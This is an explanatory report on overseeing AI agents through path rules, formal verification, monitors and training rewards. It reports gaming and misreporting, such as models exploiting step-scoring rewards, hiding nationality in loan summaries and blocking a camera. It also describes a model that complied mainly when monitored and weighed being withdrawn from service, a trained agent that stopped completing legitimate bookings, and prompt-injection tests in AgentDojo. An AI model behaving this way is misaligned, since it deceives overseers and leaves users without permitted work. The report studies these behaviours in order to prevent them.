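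ActPlane therefore enforces rules in the operating system, where it can observe programs, files and network connections. In the researchers' tests, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times more violations than four other methods and made agent tasks take 1.9% longer. But it doesn't inspect file contents, and it can't recognise every operation that has the same effect as a forbidden one. Operators who don't need to give the agent a command line can avoid much of the problem by giving it narrow tools instead.

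### Rules that change meaning in translation

Even specialists make mistakes when they turn a written policy into rules that a monitor can evaluate. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people read and write linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two of the researchers had heard a roboticist introduce the logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

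Between 2020 and 2022, 158 students from a university logic course and 29 researchers, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods, took part in surveys. They translated between English and logical formulas in both directions, and most also judged whether sample traces satisfied a formula. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. Participants made the most errors when translating English into logic, which is what a rule's author does.

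One question was about a panel with red, green and blue lights. The red light was off at the first step and on at every later step, and participants had to say whether this satisfied the formula "Red". It doesn't, because a formula without a temporal operator refers only to the first step.

The same slip would disable the shop's confirmation rule. Here are the correct formula and two plausible mistakes:

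| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| G(*refund* → F *message*) | A message follows every refund. |
| *refund* → F *message* | If the very first call is a refund, a message follows. |
| F *refund* → F *message* | If there is a refund anywhere in the run, there is a message anywhere in the run. |

With the second formula, the monitor would almost never report a violation, since agents rarely begin with a refund. With the third, a greeting sent before the refund would count as the confirmation. Both formulas are wrong but syntactically valid, so a syntax check would accept them.

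A translator may also need facts that the policy leaves out. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. The files contained 1,127 policies that a program could in principle check, but only 26.4% included everything needed to write the rule. "Never push to main directly" is complete, but to translate "Run the full test suite before committing", the translator has to find out which command runs the tests. Of the policies about the order of events or the flow of data, 95% depended on outside information. A language model assigned these labels, and people confirmed them in a sample of 100 statements.

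Language models can do the translation, but their measured accuracy depends heavily on the task. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time, though being well-formed is a much lower standard than being correct. On Planetarium, a benchmark that tests translation of planning problems into a formal language, GPT-4o wrote valid problems 96.1% of the time but captured the intended meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is far behind current models, and planning problems differ from company policies, so these figures don't show how well a 2026 model would translate a company manual.

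A newer test, in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (October 2026), used a much easier task. A model turned the same policy sentence into a rule five times. All five rules gave the right answer in six hidden test cases, though two first needed their syntax repaired.

For whole manuals, Anand and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They had several models write MENTOR's rules from the same manuals and then measured how well guarded agents performed. This table shows the share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three of three runs:

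| Model that wrote the rules | IT operations | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet | 34% | 46% |

The standard errors are six or seven points, so the differences on the shop manual could be due to chance. On the operations manual, the choice of translator changed the success rate by a factor of two. A model that translates one manual well may therefore do worse on another.

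MENTOR also needs translation during the run, when a labeler model assigns free-text results to the categories in the rules. With the same rules, a Qwen3-8B agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks when GPT-4.1 labeled the results, but on only 7% when the small open model Gemma 4 did. Without any monitor, the same agent succeeded in all five runs on 33% of these tasks. Bad labels therefore made the monitor worse than having none.

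Anand and colleagues use one of the two main ways to check a translation. One model writes the rules while another writes sample runs and marks each as compliant or not. A program reports every disagreement, and the models revise their work until they agree or reach a limit. The researchers say agreement is evidence of a good translation but doesn't prove it. Both models could misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

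Palumbo and colleagues instead use a model that hasn't seen the original requirement to translate each formal rule back into ordinary language, then compare the result with the requirement. They distinguish coverage, meaning that every requirement has a rule, from faithfulness, meaning that the requirement behind each rule justifies it. Formal rules for the shop's policy would fail on coverage if they omitted the confirmation rule, and on faithfulness if they turned "a successful identity check" into "any identity check".

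### Rules that no longer match the tools

Rules depend on the names of tools and the format of their data. In *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (DZone, October 2026), the developer Markus Eisele describes wanting a coding agent to edit source code and tests but not the application's settings. Eisele wrote a check to run before the tool `write_file`, but the agent made its edits with another tool, `apply_diff`, so the check never ran. The edits were all acceptable, but the check would also have missed a forbidden one.

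After Eisele extended the check to four editing tools, it blocked an edit that the policy allowed, because it looked for the tool's arguments in the documented location and they weren't there. In this project, the mismatches existed from the start, but a software update that added an editing tool or moved a field could cause the same two errors in a rule that used to work.

Palumbo and colleagues list further facts that rules rely on and someone has to verify in each deployment, including who the participants are, what role each message has and which fields a tool returns. If an update made `verify_identity` return "verified" instead of "success", the shop's monitor would block every refund. The shop would notice because customers would soon complain, but it might not notice if a new tool could move money and no rule mentioned it.

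Some of these errors are easy to detect automatically. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that uses the tool definitions to generate a schema (a formal list of the tools and their arguments), then checks each new rule against it. Repeating such a check after every update would find rules that refer to a missing tool. It would not find tools that have no rule, or rules that no longer match the company's policy. If the shop started accepting identity checks by telephone, its old rule would still block run C, and the check would miss the problem because every name in the rule would still be valid.

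Path rules need clear owners and regular maintenance, as Anthropic recommends for tests. MENTOR stores each rule with the manual sentence it came from, mainly to explain refusals to the agent. An owner could also use these links to find which rules to revise when a sentence in the manual changes.

### Contradictions, unreachable steps and impossible goals

A program can examine a set of rules before any agent runs. Let *P* be the set of traces that the rules permit, and *P*<sub>G</sub> the set of traces that end in an acceptable state, as before. Three faults are then easy to define:

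- The rules contradict each other if no trace satisfies them all, so *P* = ∅.
- A step is unreachable if no trace in *P* contains it.
- The goal is impossible if no permitted trace reaches it, so *P* ∩ *P*<sub>G</sub> = ∅.

Rules can make a goal impossible without contradicting each other. Suppose the shop's fraud team forbids refunds before an identity check, and its privacy team forbids identity checks until a refund is under way. If the second rule reaches the monitor as "no identity check before a refund", the two formulas are

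¬*refund* W *check* and ¬*check* W *refund*

Two path rules can each look reasonable to the team that wrote them but together make refunds impossible. Suppose one rule requires an identity check before any refund, and another requires a refund before any identity check. Neither action can come first, so the agent can never do either. A test for contradictions would still pass, because the agent can satisfy both rules by transferring every customer to a human.

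Programs find such faults more reliably than language models do. *Hybrid AI Patterns* reports a test in which a program checked sets of rules with planted structural faults and found every fault at every size tested. Language models that instead reviewed code and prompts of comparable size found an unreachable rule in only two or three of ten cases with 64 rules.

Workflow graphs contain similar faults. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which extracts a graph from an agent program and checks it against structural requirements and ordering rules. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects, and 55% failed a rule that required human approval. The check takes less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 steps. AgentProof works only if the graph is finite and complete before the run, so it can't check an agent that plans as it goes.

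### Possible routes and guaranteed routes

A permitted route to the goal may exist but depend on what other people do. De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, therefore ask a stricter question. They call a goal realizable if the agent has some strategy that reaches it whatever its surroundings do, within the rules of the process:

there is a strategy σ such that, for every permitted behaviour *e* of the environment, the run of σ against *e* reaches the goal

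The shop's agent can't guarantee a refund, because the customer may fail the identity check. The shop has stated the goal too strongly, but this doesn't mean the rules are wrong. The shop should instead ask for a refund if the check succeeds and a transfer to a human if it fails, which the agent can guarantee if the tools work.

De Giacomo and colleagues use the example of a travel expense claim. The traveller marks the trip as customer-facing or internal. An expense handler assesses the documents for customer-facing trips and can approve the claim, deny it or send it back. A manager decides on internal trips. If one controller directs all three people, approval is guaranteed. Claims with good documents go to the handler, who approves them, and the rest go to the manager, who approves them too.

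A traveller acting alone has no such guarantee, because the handler or the manager could deny the claim. The paper then assumes that the manager denies every internal claim, while the handler approves well-documented claims and returns the others. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the traveller can guarantee approval only by always choosing the customer-facing route. Even this seems to depend on an unstated assumption, because their formulas allow the documents to stay poor forever, in which case the handler would return the claim every time.

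These checks can take a lot of computing time. For rules in temporal logic, the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case computing time grows like 2 to the power of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is roughly the length of the rules. Many real sets of rules are far easier than the worst case. Once a program has built a monitor from the rules, checking a run takes time proportional to the run's length.

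### Lean4Agent: proving that the steps fit together

A workflow can have a valid graph and still ask for something that no earlier step provides. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, look for such gaps with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their system has three layers:

1. It checks the structure of the graph, including whether every step is reachable and whether a step reads a variable that nothing has written.
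2. It gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, and proves that the earlier steps establish every precondition.
3. After a run, it tests whether the steps really achieved their postconditions, so that developers can find the one that failed.

In one software repair workflow, the final step had to verify the repair using evidence from an earlier step. But each step ran in a separate context, so the evidence never reached the final step. The instructions looked fine to a human reader, but the second layer detected the fault.

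The proof in the second layer assumes that if a step's precondition holds, the model can carry out the step in a way that makes its postcondition true. Wang and colleagues call this assumption *LLMExec*. It only requires that success be possible, so a model that does each step correctly 95% of the time satisfies it. That model would complete a ten-step workflow only about 0.95<sup>10</sup> = 60% of the time if its errors were independent. The proof would be equally valid for a model that succeeded 50% of the time at each step.

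A workflow that fails its proof can still be useful. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows and checked them. For each of two benchmarks, they then ran three workflows that had passed and three that had failed, testing each with five models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Kimi-K2.5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B).

| Tasks | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference (95% interval) |
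|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software repairs | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 points (10.0 to 19.6) |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 points (5.7 to 13.1) |

Agents using workflows whose proofs failed still solved over 40% of the software tasks, probably because a capable model can often find missing information itself. The comparison involved only 12 workflows. Those that passed also tended to have better retry loops and more precise variables, so fixing a failed proof might not improve results by the full difference between the two groups.

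A language model wrote the preconditions and postconditions. Wang and colleagues checked all 1,460 by hand and found 36 errors (2.5%), 34 of which made a condition too permissive. Correcting the errors changed none of the verdicts. The error rate is much lower than in the Planetarium results, but describing one step at a time is easier than formalising a whole problem.

### What a proof covers

Each method proves something about a model of the agent's work, so the proof applies to real runs only to the extent that the model matches them.

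| Method | What a pass proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProof | No path through the graph breaks the rules it checked. | The agent follows the graph, and the graph describes the program accurately. |
| Lean4Agent, second layer | Earlier steps establish what each later step needs. | The written conditions are right, and the model can carry out each step. |
| Realizability check | Some strategy reaches the goal against every permitted behaviour of the environment. | The environment obeys the process rules, and the agent observes everything relevant. |

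A proof that a monitor blocks every forbidden call needs no assumptions about the model, because the monitor blocks those calls whatever the model outputs. Assumptions are needed to prove that the agent will finish the task, since the model can fail to take a permitted route. Even a realizability proof shows only that a good strategy exists, not that the agent will use it.

Both kinds of proof depend on the tools working correctly. If `verify_identity` returned "success" for an impostor, the monitor would enforce the refund rule as proved, and the money would still go to the wrong person. The proofs also cover only the formal rules, which may misstate the policy behind them. Dantas and colleagues warn that a checker working from a wrong formula can report no violations in an unsafe plan.

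### Testing whether agents use the workflow

Tests can examine what the proofs assume about the model. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) adapt the standard software-testing practice of measuring how much of a program the tests have exercised. Their method lists everything a workflow declares and then tries to make each item happen.

One example is an airline's customer service workflow, with one agent that directs enquiries, one that answers common questions and one that changes seats. The workflow declares 13 items: the three agents, two permitted tool uses, four forbidden tool uses and four handovers between agents. A language model writes customer requests designed to trigger each item, and a program checks whether the item occurred. Coverage is the share of items that at least one test triggered. A forbidden use counts as covered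 only if a test provokes a refusal or an attempted call, because the absence of a call doesn't show that the restriction works.

In May 2026, Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten workflows built with OpenAI's toolkit for agents. Their tests triggered 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 handovers. It is unclear from these figures whether the rest are unreachable in practice or the tests were not good enough. In 23 of 248 cases, the tests got an agent to make a forbidden call.

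Such tests are also useful after an update, because a small edit can remove a restriction or add a connection without breaking the usual tasks, and tests of the final result may miss the change. Even full coverage would not prove the workflow correct or safe. In the airline example, the seat-changing agent could use its permitted tool in every test and still give each passenger the wrong seat.

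## Should agents be trained on their path or on their result?

A monitor can block a forbidden call, but it doesn't change the model, which may keep proposing the same call. Developers can change the model through training, by rewarding good final results, acceptable steps, or both. In the refund example, rewarding only results can teach an agent to skip the identity check, as in run B, while rewarding only steps can teach it to check the customer's identity and then refund the wrong item, as in run D.

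### What a reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a score for the final answer an outcome reward and a score for the intermediate steps a process reward. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused a success or failure.

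A widely used method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward *r* gets the advantage

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the four refund runs form one group, and each test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the advantages are:

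| Run | Reward for the result | Reward for obeying the path rule | Half for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (checks identity, refunds the lamp) | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| B (no identity check) | +0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| C (relies on a colleague's check) | +0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| D (refunds the wrong item) | −1.73 | +1.00 | −0.58 |

Rewarding results reinforces run B as strongly as run A. Over many cases it might even favour B, because genuine customers sometimes mistype an answer or leave during the check. Rewarding obedience to the rule reinforces run D as strongly as run A, and would also reinforce an agent that did nothing, since the rule only forbids actions and doesn't require any.

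The mixed reward favours only run A, but it still discourages run C, which the shop would accept. The agent also learns nothing from a group that contains only B, C and D, because all three score one half.

The shop could instead improve the outcome check by making some simulated customers impostors and counting a payment to one as a bad result. Rewarding results would then teach the agent to check identities. This works only for harms the shop foresees and includes in the simulation.

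### The early experiments on mathematics

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research lab working on AI for literature reviews, gives two early arguments for supervising steps. Developers can supervise the steps of a task even when its results come too late to learn from, as with forecasts decades ahead. And a system that isn't rewarded for measured results gains nothing by gaming the measurement. The essay concedes that in vision and language, systems trained end to end on results had replaced more structured ones.

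Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on grade-school math problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Models trained on final answers got 23.5% of the answers wrong, and models trained to imitate human worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. People then checked solutions with correct answers for mistakes in the reasoning, much as one might check an agent's successful runs for broken rules.

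The best model trained only on final answers had a mistake in 12.4% of these solutions, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained with feedback on steps. The raters often disagreed, so the size of this gap is uncertain. A model that first imitated worked solutions and then trained on final answers had mistakes in only 3.7%. Training on final answers therefore did little harm to a model that had already learned to reason well.

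*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained one reward model (a model that grades solutions) on these labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on answers. The two models had different training sets, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller controlled experiment.

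Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. They didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics. They used the reward models only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

### Reasoning models and gamed step scores

*DeepSeek-R1*, published by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, showed how much a model could learn from results alone. A program rewarded the model, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek left the reasoning itself unconstrained because human patterns of reasoning might have limited what the model could discover. For these tasks it avoided learned reward models, both those that score results and those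 that score reasoning steps, because it had found that models exploit them during large-scale training.

Other experiments show how models exploit reward models that score steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), some models learned to reply with "Thank you." or nothing. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into many trivial steps to raise the share of correct steps. Under a different scoring formula, they put the whole solution into a single step. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent's step score kept rising during training while its success rate peaked and then fell.

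A formal rule such as "no refund before a successful identity check" is harder to game than a learned model's evaluation, but an agent can still follow the rule without completing the task.

Theory gives no strong reason to prefer step rewards either. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, learning from results needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from steps. The difference can still be large in practice.

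R1-Zero's success is weaker evidence about tasks like the refund. A strange route to the right answer harms nobody in a mathematics competition, but the shop cares about the identity check for its own sake. DeepSeek also came to care about the route, because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. When training the later model R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted a slight loss in performance.

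Training on results may also encourage cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which R1-Zero exploited loopholes at a rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for the related model DeepSeek-V3. This evidence is only suggestive because it is a single comparison within one family of models.

### MONA: approving each step in advance

Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards a step for what it makes possible later. An agent can therefore learn a plan whose steps each look harmless but together amount to cheating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this incentive. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". An overseer judges how useful each step seems for the rest of the task, and later results do not affect that step's reward:

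- Ordinary training chooses step *i* to maximise *r*<sub>*i*</sub> + *r*<sub>*i*+1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*T*</sub>.
- MONA chooses step *i* to maximise *r*<sub>*i*</sub> + *approval*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Here *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the immediate reward for step *i*, and *T* is the last step. In the shop, the overseer would approve of an identity check because it can see why a refund needs one. The check would earn the same reward whether or not the refund later went through.

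Google DeepMind tested MONA in three small environments:

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write correct but trivial tests that bad code can pass | Write better tests, and code that does better on hidden tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in the summary and use it | Decide without using nationality |
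| Push one box into a hole on a small grid, watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model far behind those of December 2026. In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The agent with ordinary training almost never triggered it. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its decisions changed. So the agent passed the check on its path while still using nationality to decide.

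*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for the grid from DeepMind's released data. A small neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, and one trained with MONA never did.

Agents trained with MONA miss good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected test answers. The researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring for them.

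The method also depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what a frozen model decided from the agent's summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

Heath replaced the grid's perfect overseer with a learned one. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% for MONA with perfect approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, whereas the original experiment used about a million, so short training may explain much of the gap.

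### Training on a compliance score

In July 2026, Elkoussy and Perez used AgentLTL's compliance score, the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, to train a model with 4 billion parameters. They had 300 training examples, each requiring three to seven calls to tools that do simple arithmetic. The reward was

*R* = 0.5*C* + 0.25*K* + 0.25*e*<sup>−*d*</sup>

*C* is the compliance score. *K* is 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the correct format. *d* is the distance between the agent's trace and a reference trace, counting 1 for each extra, missing or different tool and 0.5 for each right tool with different arguments.

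The last term makes the reward stricter than the rules. One extra lookup lowers the reward by 0.16 even if it breaks no rule, while a wrong answer lowers it by 0.225. *PRO-CUA* (2026) warns of this problem in training agents to use computers, where a reward for matching a reference action can penalise valid alternatives.

The table compares the model before and after training:

| Test tasks | Right answers | Compliance score |
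|---|---|---|
| Patterns from training, new values (83 tasks) | 4.8% → 67.5% | 0.564 → 0.850 |
| Two patterns absent from training (39 tasks) | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Patterns from training, new tool names (39 tasks) | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| AgentLTL's full benchmark (360 tasks) | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

On the two unfamiliar patterns, accuracy rose by 38.5 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. The model could not have memorised these patterns, so it apparently learned something about following procedures in general. On the full benchmark, its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1 because it stopped cycling through tools without making progress.

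The tests are small, however. The gain on unfamiliar patterns was from 3 solved tasks to 18, and the model still solved none of the benchmark's tasks with branches inside nested loops. The reward also depended on right answers, so comparing the model with its untrained version doesn't isolate the effect of the compliance score. Elkoussy and Perez trained only one model, and they note that real tools are less predictable than their arithmetic ones.

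### Separate scores for computer-use agents

An agent that shops or books travel on real websites can do everything right and still fail because an item has sold out. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore give each run two scores. Their outcome score is a yes or no to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Their process score is the share of points the agent earns on a list of criteria written for the task:

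process score = points earned / points available on the criteria that apply

Process here means the quality of the work, which is broader than obeying rules. An agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page it has no password for gets full marks for process and fails on outcome. An agent loses process points for avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product or inventing information. If it buys a warranty nobody requested, it loses some process points and almost always fails on outcome.

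Process and outcome scores can differ widely. On the WebTailBench benchmark, GPT-5 passed on process in 63.5% of runs and on outcome in 39.9%. Training only on outcomes would penalize the agent for many obstacles it couldn't control. If training rewarded only process, many runs that left the user with nothing would still earn a reward.

Rosset and colleagues compared their scorer's verdicts with human labels on two sets of runs, but they did not train an agent on it. The scorer accepted 1% of the failed runs in one set and 8% in the other, but it rejected almost a third of the successful runs. As a training signal, it would rarely reward failed runs, but it would often leave successful ones unrewarded.

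Other researchers have trained agents on intermediate steps. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites a step-scoring model that raised success on Android phone tasks by 7.7 points, and a reward for reaching milestones that roughly doubled success on hard tasks. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (November 2026) describes a method that trains on results alone for the first 50 updates, then adds rewards for steps that a separate program can verify.

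### Training on a monitor's verdicts

A company that already has a monitor can use the monitor's decisions for training. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) did this in October with Qwen3-8B on three of AgentDojo's four settings, where attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. The monitor enforced a one-page security policy for each setting. Yu collected the model's own runs and formed 113 pairs, each with a successful run that broke no rule and a run the monitor would have blocked. Training then made the good run in each pair more likely and the bad one less likely.

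On tasks held out from training, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. When the bad runs used in training were ordinary failures without violations, 31.9% of runs still had a violation. So the improvement came mostly from the monitor's verdicts rather than from practice on the tasks.

After training, the agent completed 39.9% of tasks overall, up from 35.5%. But on travel tasks that required a change, such as a booking, completion fell from 64.3% to zero in the one training run with separate figures for these tasks. Yu concludes that an agent learns most from a monitor's verdicts when the training runs include both permitted and forbidden uses of the same action. If nearly every refund in the shop's training data were forbidden, the agent might learn never to issue refunds.

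Training also made the monitor less disruptive, cutting the share of runs in which it intervened from 39.2% to 8.8%. Yu keeps the monitor because the trained model still breaks rules in about one run in ten.

### Complying only when watched

A model trained on a path score might learn to comply only when something is checking its path. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) tested this with Kimi K2.6. They first trained it to value helping as many people as possible over time and to treat rules as a means to that end. They also taught it how oversight works, but did not teach it to behave differently when unobserved.

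The researchers then rewarded the model for good work and for obeying company rules that conflicted with users' interests. In one task, the rule was to sell customers an expensive plan when the free one suited them. Every training run contained a file showing that the session was monitored, so a model that complied only when monitored would earn the same reward as one that always complied.

Before this training, the model complied 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored than when unmonitored, depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points. In its written reasoning, the model often weighed the risk that reviewers would withdraw it from service, which would stop it from helping future users.

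The result depended on the implanted values. Without them, Kimi K2.6 showed no such behaviour in two of the three tasks and only some in the third, which the researchers attribute to ordinary rule-following. The full procedure also had no such effect on Nvidia's Nemotron models. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary compliance training produces agents that cheat when unobserved, but it does show that a reward can't correct such cheating if every training run looks monitored. Adding runs that look unmonitored but still penalise violations would at least give agents that always comply a different score from those that comply only when watched.

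### Trained compliance and external enforcement

Training makes an agent tend to comply, but that tendency may weaken in situations unlike those it trained on. A monitor that controls every route to the payment service stops run B regardless of what the model has learned or whether the agent can tell it is being watched. Training can still help with behavior that blocking can't produce. For example, a monitor can refuse to close a case without a confirmation message, but it can't make the agent write a good one.

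Training and monitoring can also share a weakness if they use the same rules. If the shop's rule accepts identity notes that the agent could have written itself, training may reward the agent for writing them, and a monitor with the same rule would then let the refunds through.

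## When should an overseer constrain the path, the outcome or both?

Managers and governments faced this choice long before AI agents existed. A manager can tell employees how to work or judge what they produce, and a regulator can require certain equipment or limit pollution. Older research on both focuses on what the overseer can know. We can sort agent tasks fairly well the same way, although agents differ from employees and firms in some important ways.

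### Whether anyone can judge the steps or the result

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, classifies jobs by whether the overseer understands which steps lead to a good result and whether anyone can measure that result. This gives four cases, and this table pairs Ouchi's example of each with a comparable agent task.

| Steps understood? | Result measurable? | Ouchi's example | Agent task | What to constrain |
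|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Tin-can factory | Checking a caller's identity before discussing an account | Path |
| No | Yes | Fashion boutique | Repairing a software fault that has good tests | Outcome |
| Yes | Yes | Apollo moon programme | Paying a supplier's invoice | Either, or both if failure is expensive |
| No | No | Corporate research laboratory | Choosing which research a company should fund | Neither works well |

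In the tin-can factory, a supervisor who sees every machine and worker doing the right thing knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Similarly, a company may never learn that a caller was an impostor, but it knows which questions its agent should ask to verify a caller's identity.

Nobody can write rules that make someone a good fashion buyer, but a boutique can measure each buyer's sales, profits and markdowns. Likewise, the steps for finding an unfamiliar software fault are hard to prescribe, but tests can show whether the repair works. The coding agents that now succeed without a fixed workflow do this kind of task.

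Apollo's overseers could check every step or only whether the crew came back. Ouchi expects organisations that can do either to choose the cheaper method. But a single failure would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers watched the whole process. A company that pays invoices can compare its accounts with its orders at the end of the month, but by then it may be unable to recover money sent to a fraudster, so it also has reason to check the payee before each payment.

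In the research laboratory, the value of a discovery may take decades to become clear, and no set of rules leads to a discovery. Ouchi's answer is to select people carefully and rely on the values they learned in long professional training. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the model's training, which gives weaker assurance, since Kimi K2.6 could be trained to comply mainly when it seemed to be monitored. A more cautious option is for the agent to make proposals and a person to decide. The person can't judge the proposals reliably either, but a bad proposal has no effect until somebody acts on it.

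Watching employees is expensive, and Ouchi warns that close monitoring can make them resentful and merely obedient. A program can check an agent's tool calls in milliseconds, so path rules should be worth using in more cases for agents than for people. Most of the work is then in writing and maintaining the rules and dealing with false blocks.

### Requiring a plan instead

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three kinds of rule for firms. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, performance-based rules require a result, and management-based rules require firms to analyse their own risks and plan how to control them.

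The choice of rule depends on how costly results are to measure and how much firms differ. If measurement is cheap, a performance rule can work. If firms have similar operations and their technology is stable, a technology rule can work. A management rule makes most sense when results are hard to measure and firms are too varied for one set of steps.

Food safety is one of their examples. American meat inspectors used to rely on the sight and smell of carcasses, which rarely reveal microbes. Since 1996, processors have had to identify the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where they can control them, and set a limit for each point. They must monitor those limits and record what they do when something goes wrong. The government inspects the plans and records, but each firm chooses its own limits and procedures.

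An agent could work under a similar rule. Before starting an unusual task, it would have to list the risky steps, say what evidence it needs before each one, and say when it will stop and ask. This suits work such as patient advocacy, where cases differ too much for one workflow graph and some harms don't show in the final result.

Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms know more than the regulator about how to reach the goal but lack the motivation to pursue it. A firm can therefore write a good plan that has no effect. A Massachusetts law requires firms to plan reductions in their use of toxic chemicals but doesn't require them to follow the plan. With an AI agent, a monitor can enforce the parts of the plan that the monitor can evaluate. Someone still has to judge whether the plan is good, because an agent that misunderstands a task may overlook its main risk.

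### Irreversible steps, late results and consent

An agent can make thousands of tool calls before anyone looks at the result, so the overseer should identify early which ones are irreversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists payments, deletions, password handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders. The operator should assign each of these actions an explicit level of oversight, though the level can vary. High-impact actions generally need a preview or approval before the agent takes them.

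An outcome test may also come too late or take too much work. If an agent screens job applicants, the employer finds out only after months how well the person it hired performs, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If an agent drafts legal advice, a lawyer may need nearly as long to check the draft as to write one. In such cases, the overseer can at least set path rules that require the agent to read every application or open every judgment it cites. Following these rules doesn't guarantee a good result, so the overseer should also fully check a small random sample.

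Some obligations concern the procedure itself. A patient must consent before their information is disclosed, and no outcome can make up for missing consent. In *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, human reviewers judge separately whether the wrong data were restored to their correct values and whether the user explicitly agreed to the correction after the agent described it. Only the user's own words count as consent, so an agent that repairs its mistake without telling the user passes only the first check.

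The more the work varies, the less detailed a path can be. Thousands of refunds under one policy may justify a workflow graph, but a mixed stream of requests does not. Ouchi thinks an organisation can write a fairly small set of rules for about 90% of events and let a superior settle the rest. The shop's `transfer_to_human` tool similarly lets the agent pass the remaining cases to a person.

### How much completed work is a violation worth?

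When an overseer could use either approach, the choice depends on the cost of a violation relative to the value of a completed task. Take an invented example with 1,000 tasks. A free agent completes 850 and commits 170 violations, while a constrained agent completes 750 and commits 15. If a completed task is worth 1 and a violation costs *c*, the agents' work is worth

850 − 170*c* and 750 − 15*c*

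These are equal when 155*c* = 100, so the constrained agent is better once a violation costs more than about 0.65 of a completed task. The general formula is

threshold = completed tasks lost / violations avoided

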